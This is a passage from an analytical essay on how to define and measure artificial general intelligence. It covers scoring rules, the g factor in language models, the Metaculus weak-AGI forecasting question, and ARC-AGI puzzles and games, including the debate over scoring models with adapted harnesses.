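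That is a good argument against the plain average, but the stricter rules have problems too. A blind person would score zero under the minimum rule, and nobody would conclude that blind people lack general intelligence. Small changes near zero also have large effects on the geometric mean. If the lopsided system gained a single point in each of its empty domains, its total would rise only from 50 to 55, but its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 32%. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 because the formula replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, since a single zero would otherwise make the whole mean zero. If that number had been 1%, the result would have been about 39.

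The stricter rules also depend on how finely someone divides the list, because each extra division adds another chance of a zero. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score there falls from 70% to 19%, all because of the card-sorting test, which is worth one point in a hundred. As outside support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to the roughly 18% that its Pro version scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning test. But percentages from different tests are not on the same scale, so two near matches are weak evidence. For a system that is supposed to be broad and only modestly capable, a low minimum score in every domain is probably more useful than any average, because it would exclude lopsided systems without making the whole result depend on whether a score is zero or just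 above it.

### Do the abilities rise together?

Psychologists also use "general intelligence" in another sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a common factor, *g*, to explain it. In this sense, a set of abilities is general to the extent that scores on them rise and fall together, regardless of how many there are. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in language models, treating the models as test-takers and the benchmarks as tests. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models from 2019 to 2025, but more than half of the scores are missing.

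On the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairs correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. Krakauer then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variance among test-takers. On five benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, this combination accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models. The usual figure for people is 40 to 60%. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found about 66% in a sample of 591 models.

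Much of the 90% probably reflects improvement over time. Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate across several years of models, just as shoe size and vocabulary do among children aged five to fifteen. Krakauer acknowledges this, and adds that the models share training data and that developers tune them to known benchmarks. Comparing models from the same period removes part of the problem. On a set of four benchmarks, the common factor accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived.

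Krakauer takes the fall as a sign that models are beginning to specialise, some in long chains of reasoning and others in broad recall. This may well be true, but four models are too few to establish it, as Krakauer partly concedes. An analysis of four models produces at most three components, so the largest must account for at least a third of the variance whatever the data. The best models had also come close to full marks on some of the older tests by then, which narrows the gaps between their scores and can weaken the correlations even if the underlying abilities still rise together.

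Even a strong common factor would not show that models are broad, because if every model scores zero on an ability, the scores do not vary and the ability drops out of the analysis. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories, and a study of correlations among such models would not reveal that gap. A common factor does justify ranking models with a single number. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes such an index, with GPT-5 at 150 and Claude Fable 5, from ten months later, at about 162.5. The index does not set a score at which a model becomes general.

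### Objections to any general scale

Some researchers think it is a mistake to measure generality with a list of tasks, because no list has a better claim than any other to be the right one. Majumdar (2026) states this objection mathematically in *The Relativity of AGI*. To call a system an AGI, someone has to specify a family of tasks, a probability distribution for how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computing and time. The system's generality is then its average performance on tasks drawn from that distribution. Suppose a writing program succeeds at 90% of writing tasks and 10% of drawing tasks, and a drawing program does the reverse. If 70% of the tasks are writing, the writing program scores 66% and the drawing program 34%. If 70% are drawing, the scores swap. Majumdar concludes that a claim about AGI with no stated distribution is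 undefined rather than false.

Majumdar is right about this, but the point does not count against scales that state their tasks and weights, as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues does. Some comparisons also hold under any weighting. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights can rank it below GPT-4. But the choice of weights can decide a comparison between a model and a person, because each is better than the other at something.

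Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make a system lose its AGI status. How much this matters depends on what "small" means. If only a few tasks change, the average success rate can barely move. For example, if 1% of the tasks are replaced, a system that succeeded on 90% of the original set still succeeds on at least 89% of the new one. It can lose its AGI status only if it was already close to the pass mark. But if every task changes slightly, such as by being reworded, the average can fall a long way, so a good test has to check for this.

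A further result is that no procedure, including one that an AI runs on itself, can certify every AGI with certainty. The argument resembles the proof of Rice's theorem, that no program can always tell from another program's code whether it has a given kind of behaviour. The same limit applies to most interesting properties of software, such as whether a program will ever crash, and engineers rely on testing instead. A random sample of 1,000 tasks gives a system's success rate to within about three percentage points, 95% of the time. This is precise enough for a pass mark, but it doesn't measure performance on tasks outside the distribution sampled.

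Majumdar also finds "human-level" too vague to define anything, since people differ in schooling, culture and the tools they use. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and deny that human intelligence is general at all. They think evolution made people specialists in what their ancestors needed to survive, such as moving around and understanding what they see. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, seems good at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and that it is no longer hard to write a program that plays much better. If people are specialists, a machine that matches a well-educated adult is a specialist too. Goldfeder and colleagues would therefore replace AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning systems that can learn to beat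 people at anything important people do and can also do things people can't.

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems: "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots". Their argument is stronger, because an old laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable, so this kind of generality does not distinguish people from laptops.

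But Goldfeder and colleagues' argument counts less against weak AGI than against more ambitious ideas of AGI. A general practitioner doesn't treat every disease, but the word "general" still usefully distinguishes her from a heart surgeon. Likewise, a person and Deep Blue may both be specialists relative to all possible problems, but only the person can cook, read a map, settle an argument and learn a trade. Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem averages over all possible problems, and almost all of those have no pattern to learn, so nobody needs a machine that solves them. They also call one of Morris and colleagues' definitions infeasible, because no finite system could perform at or above human level on so wide a range of tasks. The Emerging level doesn't require that, and Morris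 and colleagues' examples of it were products people were already using.

Goldfeder and colleagues are more persuasive when they suggest measuring how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar task. This is close to the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Such a measure depends less on a fixed list of tasks, but someone still has to choose the unfamiliar ones, and the phrase "anything important" does little to narrow that choice.

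## "Weakly general AI" as a forecasting question

People who forecast dates cannot wait for researchers to agree on a scale of generality, so they choose a few tasks and set pass marks. The best-known example is the Metaculus question about the first "weakly general AI", which a user named Anthony opened in January 2020. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the full text. To qualify, a system must do four things:

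1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize. This was a chatbot contest in which judges exchanged messages with a person and a program and tried to tell which was which.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve by common sense.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020. The system must work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
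4. Learn Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984, from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A system has to pass all four tests and be "unified", meaning integrated enough that it can, for example, explain how it solved an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. Anthony added the second condition to exclude a bundle of specialised programs. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when developers credibly state that their existing system could pass. Anthony and two AI experts he chooses vote on disputed cases.

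The text describes all four tests as easy for a typical college-educated person. This is not quite right, since three quarters of SAT takers score below the 75th percentile, which was 600 out of 800 in 2016. But the bar is much lower than in Gubrud's definition or OpenAI's charter.

### How the forecast moved

The Metaculus question's URL contains what appears to be an older title, which referred to the first "artificial general intelligence system". The current title is more modest and fits the tests better.

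In early 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus was around 2050. It later dropped to January 2026, according to a post by the Lifeboat Foundation. It was 18 October 2025 when the play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened on Manifold. The forecast moved later as those dates approached. In September 2025 the median was 16 April 2027, and by late October it was 17 October 2027.

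In mid-2026 the question was still open. About 1,800 people had made forecasts, and Metaculus gave a median of 3 September 2027, with half the probability between late September 2026 and November 2029. These figures probably predate OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI said at the launch that AGI had probably arrived. This statement would not resolve the Metaculus question, because the developers would have to say that Astra can pass these four tests.

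### The three tests that language models passed, more or less

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, went through the list in a social media post and concluded that only the Atari game was left, according to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*. His count is a fair summary of what AI systems could do, but it relies on a generous reading of the conditions.

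The Winograd test is the simplest to check. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. One suitable version named in the question is WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 such problems. Its makers filtered out problems that a program could solve from word associations alone. Blockchain News lists OpenAI's GPT-3 among the models that Mollick credited with meeting milestones, but GPT-3 scored only about 78% on WinoGrande in 2020. It came close to 90% on an older set of 273 Winograd problems, which had been on the web for years. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023, just short of the required 90%. By then, models trained on WinoGrande's practice problems had passed 90%. Today's general models are much stronger than GPT-4 and would very probably pass without such training.

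GPT-4 also scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the required 600. OpenAI supplied images only for the questions that needed them, whereas the Metaculus test uses pictures of whole pages. Later models read photographed pages easily, so the limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is a bigger problem. Developers train their models on a large part of the public web, which contains many practice SATs, and they don't publish a full list of their training data. The leading models may all exceed the limit, and outsiders cannot check.

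The Turing test leaves the most room for argument. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a 2023 post, describes the contest's finals, in which four judges each questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver, and none ever did. The organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and then ended the contest, before modern language models could enter. Metaculus' separate question about the prize, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, resolved as "Ambiguous".

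The post's author thought this was the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one, where a judge who finds a weakness can keep pressing on it. A program can also give itself away by answering too well. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the lesser bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that most people asked for the population of Norway would say they had no idea. Chance also affects the result. If a program were indistinguishable from a person, each judge would in effect toss a coin, and the program would fool at least two of the four judges only 11 times in 16 (about 69%), so it is hard to say what "reliably" passing such a test would mean.

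The best evidence for a pass comes from an experiment that two researchers at the University of California, San Diego, published in 2025. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at once, then picked which was the human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to play a young, internet-savvy person, and 36% of the time without those instructions. GPT-4.5 therefore passed a Turing test, but a considerably easier one than the Loebner finals, because the judges were students and paid online volunteers who had a fifth of the time that Loebner judges had.

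### Why an Atari game outlasted the rest

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through an underground temple where one mistimed jump is fatal. The first reward is a key in the opening room. To reach it, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, swing across on a rope, climb down again, jump over a rolling skull and climb up. A reinforcement learning program that begins by pressing buttons at random almost never reaches the key, so it has almost no rewards to learn from. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program did better than a professional games tester at many games, but scored zero at this one.

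In 2018 OpenAI got around this by rewarding a program for reaching unfamiliar places. One network with fixed random weights turned each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learned to predict those numbers. The second network predicted poorly on screens it had rarely seen, so its error could serve as a bonus for exploring. GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that’s better at Montezuma’s Revenge than humans* reports that the best version found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally all of them. Two years later DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline score on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, thought this was probably enough to settle a forecast that AI researchers had made in a 2016 survey.

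Neither program meets the Metaculus condition. OpenAI's needed about two billion frames, which at 60 frames a second is more than 9,000 hours, over ninety times the limit. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human baseline on every game, and a successor in 2022 needed 390 million, which is still about 1,800 hours. Beating a human's score is also different from exploring every room. These programs can only play Atari games, so they would fail the other three tests even if they learned within 100 hours. whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* calls the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and Agent57 appeared. But these were two separate systems, and the requirement for a unified system exists to rule out such combinations.

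Language models, by contrast, could attempt the other three tests because those consist mostly of text, but they struggled with the game, which requires judging distances on a screen, timing jumps and remembering what killed the player on the last attempt. When whybyfire tried video games on Operator, an OpenAI agent from early 2025 that controlled a web browser, the agent had trouble with spatial relationships and contrasting colours. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* describes a paper arguing that truly general game-playing would mean learning an unfamiliar game in perhaps tens of hours, as a skilled person does, and that this would probably require entirely new architectures. The prediction about architectures looks weaker now that Astra, with software that preserved its reasoning, has nearly completed the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

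Researchers and companies also had little reason to try Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers regarded the game as a solved benchmark by about 2020, and companies that sell chatbots and coding agents gain nothing from one that can play it. In the GPT-4-era discussion *Is weakly general AI already possible*, one commenter thought the remaining uncertainty might be mostly about when OpenAI or a similar company would find the project worthwhile. Another remarked that it would be "amusing" if a text-based system failed only on the "technicality" of Montezuma's Revenge, which is roughly what happened by Mollick's count.

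Astra is a much more natural candidate than either kind of earlier system. According to Franzen, it works across browsers, websites and desktop applications much as a person does, and an Atari emulator is a desktop application. A demonstration would have to show that Astra visited all 24 rooms and stayed within the 100 hours. Two problems would remain. Astra has probably read walkthroughs of the game during training, and a player who already knows the route is not learning it from "just visual inputs". Astra could also write a small reinforcement-learning program, train it on the game and let it play. Anthony's wording is unclear about whether that would be one system using a tool or two systems. Counting them as two is probably better, because a person who wrote such a program would not normally claim to have learned the game.

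### What a pass would show

A system might pass every test in the question and still show very little generality. A company could take an existing language model and train it further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The result would be a single network that could discuss its answers, which would satisfy the requirement for a unified system. But it might be no better than before at tasks outside the question, or even worse. DeepMind had already gone some way in this direction in 2022 with Gato, a single network that learned several hundred tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm.

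The best protection against this is the Turing test. A company can train a model for three known tests, but it cannot know what a hostile judge will ask over 25 minutes. The judge might teach the system a new card game, return to a remark from 20 minutes earlier or ask it to explain a joke. A pass in the full Loebner format would therefore be decent evidence of breadth, at least in conversation. Five-minute chats with untrained judges remove most of that protection. Mollick and others have been more willing to read the Turing test condition loosely than any other, even though it did the most to make the forecasting question a test of general intelligence.

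The other tests also reflect what AI researchers found difficult in January 2020. Winograd schemas seemed to require common sense, and Montezuma's Revenge was famous because an otherwise successful program had failed at it. The tests were reasonable proxies for wider abilities at the time, but a proxy stops working once a system can pass it without having the ability it stands for. Language models could resolve pronouns years before they could reliably do a day's work. All four tasks are also short compared with a job, so a system could pass every one and still be unable to replace an office worker, though weak AGI doesn't necessarily require that ability.

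Many forecasters also seem to answer the question's title rather than its criteria. In late October 2025, the factors that users listed on the question's page as likely to bring the date forward or push it back included a war over Taiwan, more reliable chains of agent actions, delays in connecting data centres to the electricity grid, and long-term contracts for computing. None was about Atari, the SAT or the Loebner Prize. Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median forecast in mid-2026 was 28. That interval is sensible to forecast if weak AGI marks a stage of technical progress, but much less so if its date depends on when someone runs a test on an old video game.

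Some forecasters do read the detailed criteria. One bettor on Manifold bet "no" because of Montezuma's Revenge and the unified-system requirement. The median therefore mixes forecasts about two different events, and nobody knows in what proportion. People who quote it usually leave out the criteria. PauseAI's *Timelines to AGI*, from a group that campaigns to halt AI development, gives the forecast as a 50% chance of "weak AGI" by 2027, beside dates from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The Lifeboat Foundation's post called it a prediction of "weak human-like AI", though none of the four tests requires a system to be human-like.

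The case for keeping the question anyway is that forecasts about it, like Simon and Newell's about chess, can be shown to be wrong. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini complains that people with confident opinions about AI tend to avoid refutable claims. A test with fixed pass marks, even a flawed one, prevents this. When the median forecast was October 2025, it implied an even chance of success by then, and anyone could later see that the question was still open. Fixed criteria also mean that enthusiasts could not count GPT-4's release as success and that sceptics cannot add a fifth test once a system passes the existing four. The Manifold market instead resolved "yes" if "industry experts" agreed that weak AGI had arrived, and one user refused to bet on those terms, saying that such experts are biased.

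This is a good defence of the question as a way to score forecasters, although the vote by Anthony and two experts means that even these criteria require some judgement. It is a weaker defence of the question as a definition. The question would supply the written target that the engineering claim needs, and larger and better-trained language models passed three of the four tests, at least on a loose reading, without a method designed for any of them. The engineering claim therefore looks strong by this standard, but only because the standard is so low.

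### The stricter question

The stricter Metaculus question, about the first "general AI system", came later, and its web address describes it as a stronger operationalization. It keeps the requirement for a unified system but replaces all four tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the Metaculus question's criteria.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
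|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Loebner-style Turing test | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas | At least 75% in every subject of a broad question set, and 90% on average |
| Problem-solving | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics | 90% of interview-level programming problems, on the first attempt |
| Action | Explore Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions |
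| Median, late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Median, mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The most important changes are the longer conversation and the model car. Judges who are trying to expose the machine can explore far more in two hours than in 25 minutes. To build the car, a system has to control a robot well enough to handle small parts, so software alone cannot qualify. The human standard also changes, because each task need only be one that at least some humans can complete. Hardly anyone could score 90% across the question set, whose 57 subjects range from law to abstract algebra.

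The second question is looser in one respect, because the system needs to pass only one Turing test, rather than pass "reliably". But its question set is flawed: in 2024 researchers found errors in 57% of the virology questions they sampled. A system could therefore score below the required 75% on virology despite knowing the subject perfectly, or pass by memorising the faulty answers.

The gap between the two medians shrank from nearly six years in October 2025 to just over three in mid-2026, almost entirely because forecasters moved the stricter question's date earlier. Faster general progress would explain this if the weaker question's date depends mainly on one neglected game. Or forecasters may simply have become more optimistic about robots.

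A small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that even the stricter criteria would admit something short of AGI. Its creator worried that a model unable to develop new abilities for itself could still pass.

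## Generality as the ability to learn new tasks

A company could train a model specifically for most of the Metaculus tests. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that every test of skill at known tasks has this weakness, and that a test of intelligence should instead measure how efficiently a system learns tasks that neither it nor its developers have seen.

Chollet starts from the idea that skill is evidence of different things in people and in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. Deep Blue's programmers did the learning and wrote the result into the program, so its skill is evidence of their intelligence and very little evidence of the machine's.

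Developers can also produce skill with training data. A program could store billions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and copy the move from whichever stored situation looks most like the current one. With enough data it would play very well, but it would fail as soon as someone changed the rules. Chollet's real example was OpenAI Five, which practised the game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Once it was opened to the public, ordinary players needed only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

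Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with, and what it then experiences, into new skills. The definition has four terms:

- *Scope* is the range of tasks that count. Chollet thinks human tasks are the only sensible choice for now, because no intelligence copes with every possible problem.
- *Priors* are whatever the system has at the start that already helps with the task.
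- *Experience* is the useful new information it gets while practising. A lesson it has already absorbed adds nothing.
- *Generalization difficulty* is how far the test differs from the practice.

Chollet measures difficulty, priors and experience by the length of computer programs. If someone who already had the shortest program for the practice examples would still have to write new code amounting to 40% of the length of the shortest program that does well on the test, the difficulty is 0.4. Priors and experience are fractions of the same kind, and the core of the formula is difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. On a task of difficulty 0.4, a system whose priors and experience add up to 0.2 scores 2, while one that needed 0.8 to reach the same skill scores 0.5. The full formula averages this over many tasks and gives more weight to the ones people value.

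Intelligence comes in degrees under this definition, and there is no score at which general intelligence begins. The definition still allows for weak AGI, which would be a system that could learn a wide range of tasks but needed much more practice than a person.

A dialogue called *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) includes the objection that the ordinary, broad idea of intelligence probably doesn't reduce to efficient learning. This seems right. A surgeon who took twice as long to train as her classmates may still be the best in the hospital, and her patients care only about that. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. It is most useful for asking how a system will cope with tasks nobody thought to list, a question that lists of tasks leave open.

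### Puzzles with hidden rules

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet's practical substitute was a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles draw only on ideas that people seem to have from infancy, such as objects, small numbers and basic geometry. A person needs about 30 seconds per puzzle, and according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

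In 2019 Chollet wrote that systems with more built-in knowledge than this should not take the test, because they would have an unfair advantage. Taken strictly, that rules out every language model. Even so, most of the interest in ARC-AGI now comes from testing language models on it, and the designers rely on secret and unusual puzzles to limit how much the models' knowledge helps.

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 87.5% with a very large computing budget. Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that passing the test "does not equate to achieving AGI", and that o3 might score under 30% on the next version.

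That version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. It kept the grids but made the rules harder, for example by requiring several steps in sequence or using shapes as symbols. People need about five minutes per puzzle. In May 2025 o3 scored 3%. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, treated results like this, together with slow progress on other problems that people find easy, as strong evidence that AGI was not close. Progress on these puzzles, at least, soon sped up. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with extra software from the startup Poetiq, scored 75% on the public puzzles that December. A year later Yi-Chia Chen won the grand prize with 91.25% on hidden puzzles in an offline run, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records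 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

Some of this skill probably reflects training on similar puzzles rather than an ability to learn new tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, says in *ARC-AGI-3* that it believes leading models have trained, deliberately or not, on so many similar puzzles that they hardly need to adapt to new ones. Its evidence includes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colour 3 as green and colour 6 as magenta. Those are the right names for ARC puzzles, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. That is more than ten times o3's score, though the model is far too small to be a general one.

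### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. No instructions explain what the controls do or what counts as winning.

In the public game ls20, pressing a key moves a small block, so the block is apparently the player. Some areas turn out to be walls. A bar shrinks with every move, and when it runs out the player loses one of three lives. A pattern in the corner of the screen differs from the one on a box in the maze, and the box doesn't open when the block reaches it. When the block crosses a certain tile, the corner pattern rotates. The player has to work out that the corner pattern is the key to the box, and that the tile can turn it to match the box's pattern. Later levels build on what the player learned in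 earlier ones. Random key presses solve the first level about once in 355 tries, which the designers accept because that level is a tutorial. On later levels, they allow random play to succeed at most once in 10,000 tries.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take. If *h* is the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, and *a* is the system's number, the system earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the median earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. A system that takes fewer actions than the median gets only limited extra credit. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a system that matched people on the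 first three levels and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40%. The overall score is the average across games.

The foundation says "humans can solve 100%" of the games, but this does not mean that a typical person scores 100%. The comparison leaves out everyone who gave up on a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

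The score also counts only moves. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a system can think and run code for as long as it likes between moves without losing any credit. In Chollet's terms, the score measures experience during the game and ignores priors, including everything in the training data. (That people learn from far less data is one of the main objections to current methods.)

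Squaring the ratio makes the score a poor measure of weak AGI in particular. A system that could learn every game but took three times as many moves as people would score 11%. The foundation also stops a run after five times the human number of moves, so a system that needed six times as many would score zero, the same as a system that learned nothing. To find out whether a system learns slowly but generally, a tester would need to report how many levels it eventually finished.

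### From under 1% to 100%

The foundation normally runs every model in the same simple harness, which it calls the standard one. Since September it has also reported scores with an adapted harness that uses features from the model's own developer. These are results on the private games, mostly as ARC Prize Foundation, OpenAI and Faisal give them:

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
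|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the 79% figure for Fable in November, and Faisal gives 81.2% for early December. Chollet had guessed that a leading model would take about a year to saturate the test, depending on how much developers targeted it, but saturation took less than six months.

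ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapted harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the best adapted run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, whereas the human testers cost about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses.

### What the adapted harness keeps

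The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after each move and keeps only its visible reply. OpenAI found in July that GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore working out each game almost from scratch at every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One screen takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could look back at most about 40 screens.

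The adapted harness changes both. It keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction. Neither feature contains information about the games, and OpenAI already used both in its own products.

ARC Prize did not test the two features separately, so it isn't clear whether keeping private reasoning or compaction matters more. It ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and even at "none", the adapted harness raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%. There should be little private reasoning to keep at that setting, so compaction probably accounts for much of the gain. The adapted runs used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, so the gain didn't come from extra computing.

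Whatever Astra learns during a game has to be in the text it carries forward. In s5i5, a game with a rotating hub and bars of adjustable length, it invented a shorthand for its plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In a separate test, it could also write and run programs. For tu93, a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others for combat and moving patrols, and one that checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. Whether a system can keep such lessons after the game ends is a separate question about lasting memory.

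### Grading the model or the whole system

OpenAI interpreted its July result as showing that the model already had the ability but the settings had hidden it. With the two features turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Gemini, another company's model, gained about as much from an adapted harness, which strengthened the case for this interpretation. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.16% to 99.95%, but Strands Agents makes the harness it tested, so ARC Prize's own runs are better evidence.

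The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the opposite reading in its title. When Astra was released, the opening summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The Next Web objected that the model scores far lower on the benchmark's own software. In March the foundation had given a good reason for distrusting harnesses. It had hired researchers to build some using three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game it scored 0% either way. A harness like that can contain its designers' understanding of particular games, which is what Chollet meant by "buying" skill with priors.

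I think this worry applies much less to Astra's adapted harness, because keeping and summarising notes would be equally useful for filing taxes. The human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so a test that wipes a model's reasoning after every move is harder in that respect than the one they took. This makes 99.9% the fairer number for comparing Astra with people. However, the testers had no tools for writing and running programs, and ARC Prize attributes results obtained with such tools to the model and its tools together.

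The standard score is still useful because it measures how well a model selects what to write down without being told. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard test conditions. But the claim that weak AGI is an engineering problem is about what people can build, so the whole system should be graded, provided its builders put in no knowledge of the test and describe everything they added.

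*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that meets the second condition better than the first. It runs an open Qwen model on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. Frieder also compressed the model heavily, and the selected entry switched to specially trained weights after six hours. Frieder attributes the result to many such choices rather than to any single component. Progress on an engineering problem should look like this, but Frieder designed the system for these contests, so its score is weak evidence of generality.

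Harnesses explain only part of the progress. On the standard harness alone, OpenAI's models went from 0.2% in March to 62.7% in September. That rise came mostly from changes to the models, which OpenAI has described only broadly as work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Keeping reasoning and summarising it is clearly engineering, but outsiders cannot tell whether the training also needed a new idea, or how many similar games the models practised on. If they practised on thousands of close relatives of the private games, much of the score reflects skill gained from practice rather than the ability to learn new tasks. The designers tried to prevent this by making the private games differ from the public ones and rejecting games that were too alike. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate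 programs.

### After saturation

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, it had said that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, because the games are small, have fixed rules and clear endings, and always respond to the same move in the same way, unlike most of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed by the model's symbolic notes but thought the key question was how robust the ability is. He expected many failures on open-ended work, where answers are hard to check.

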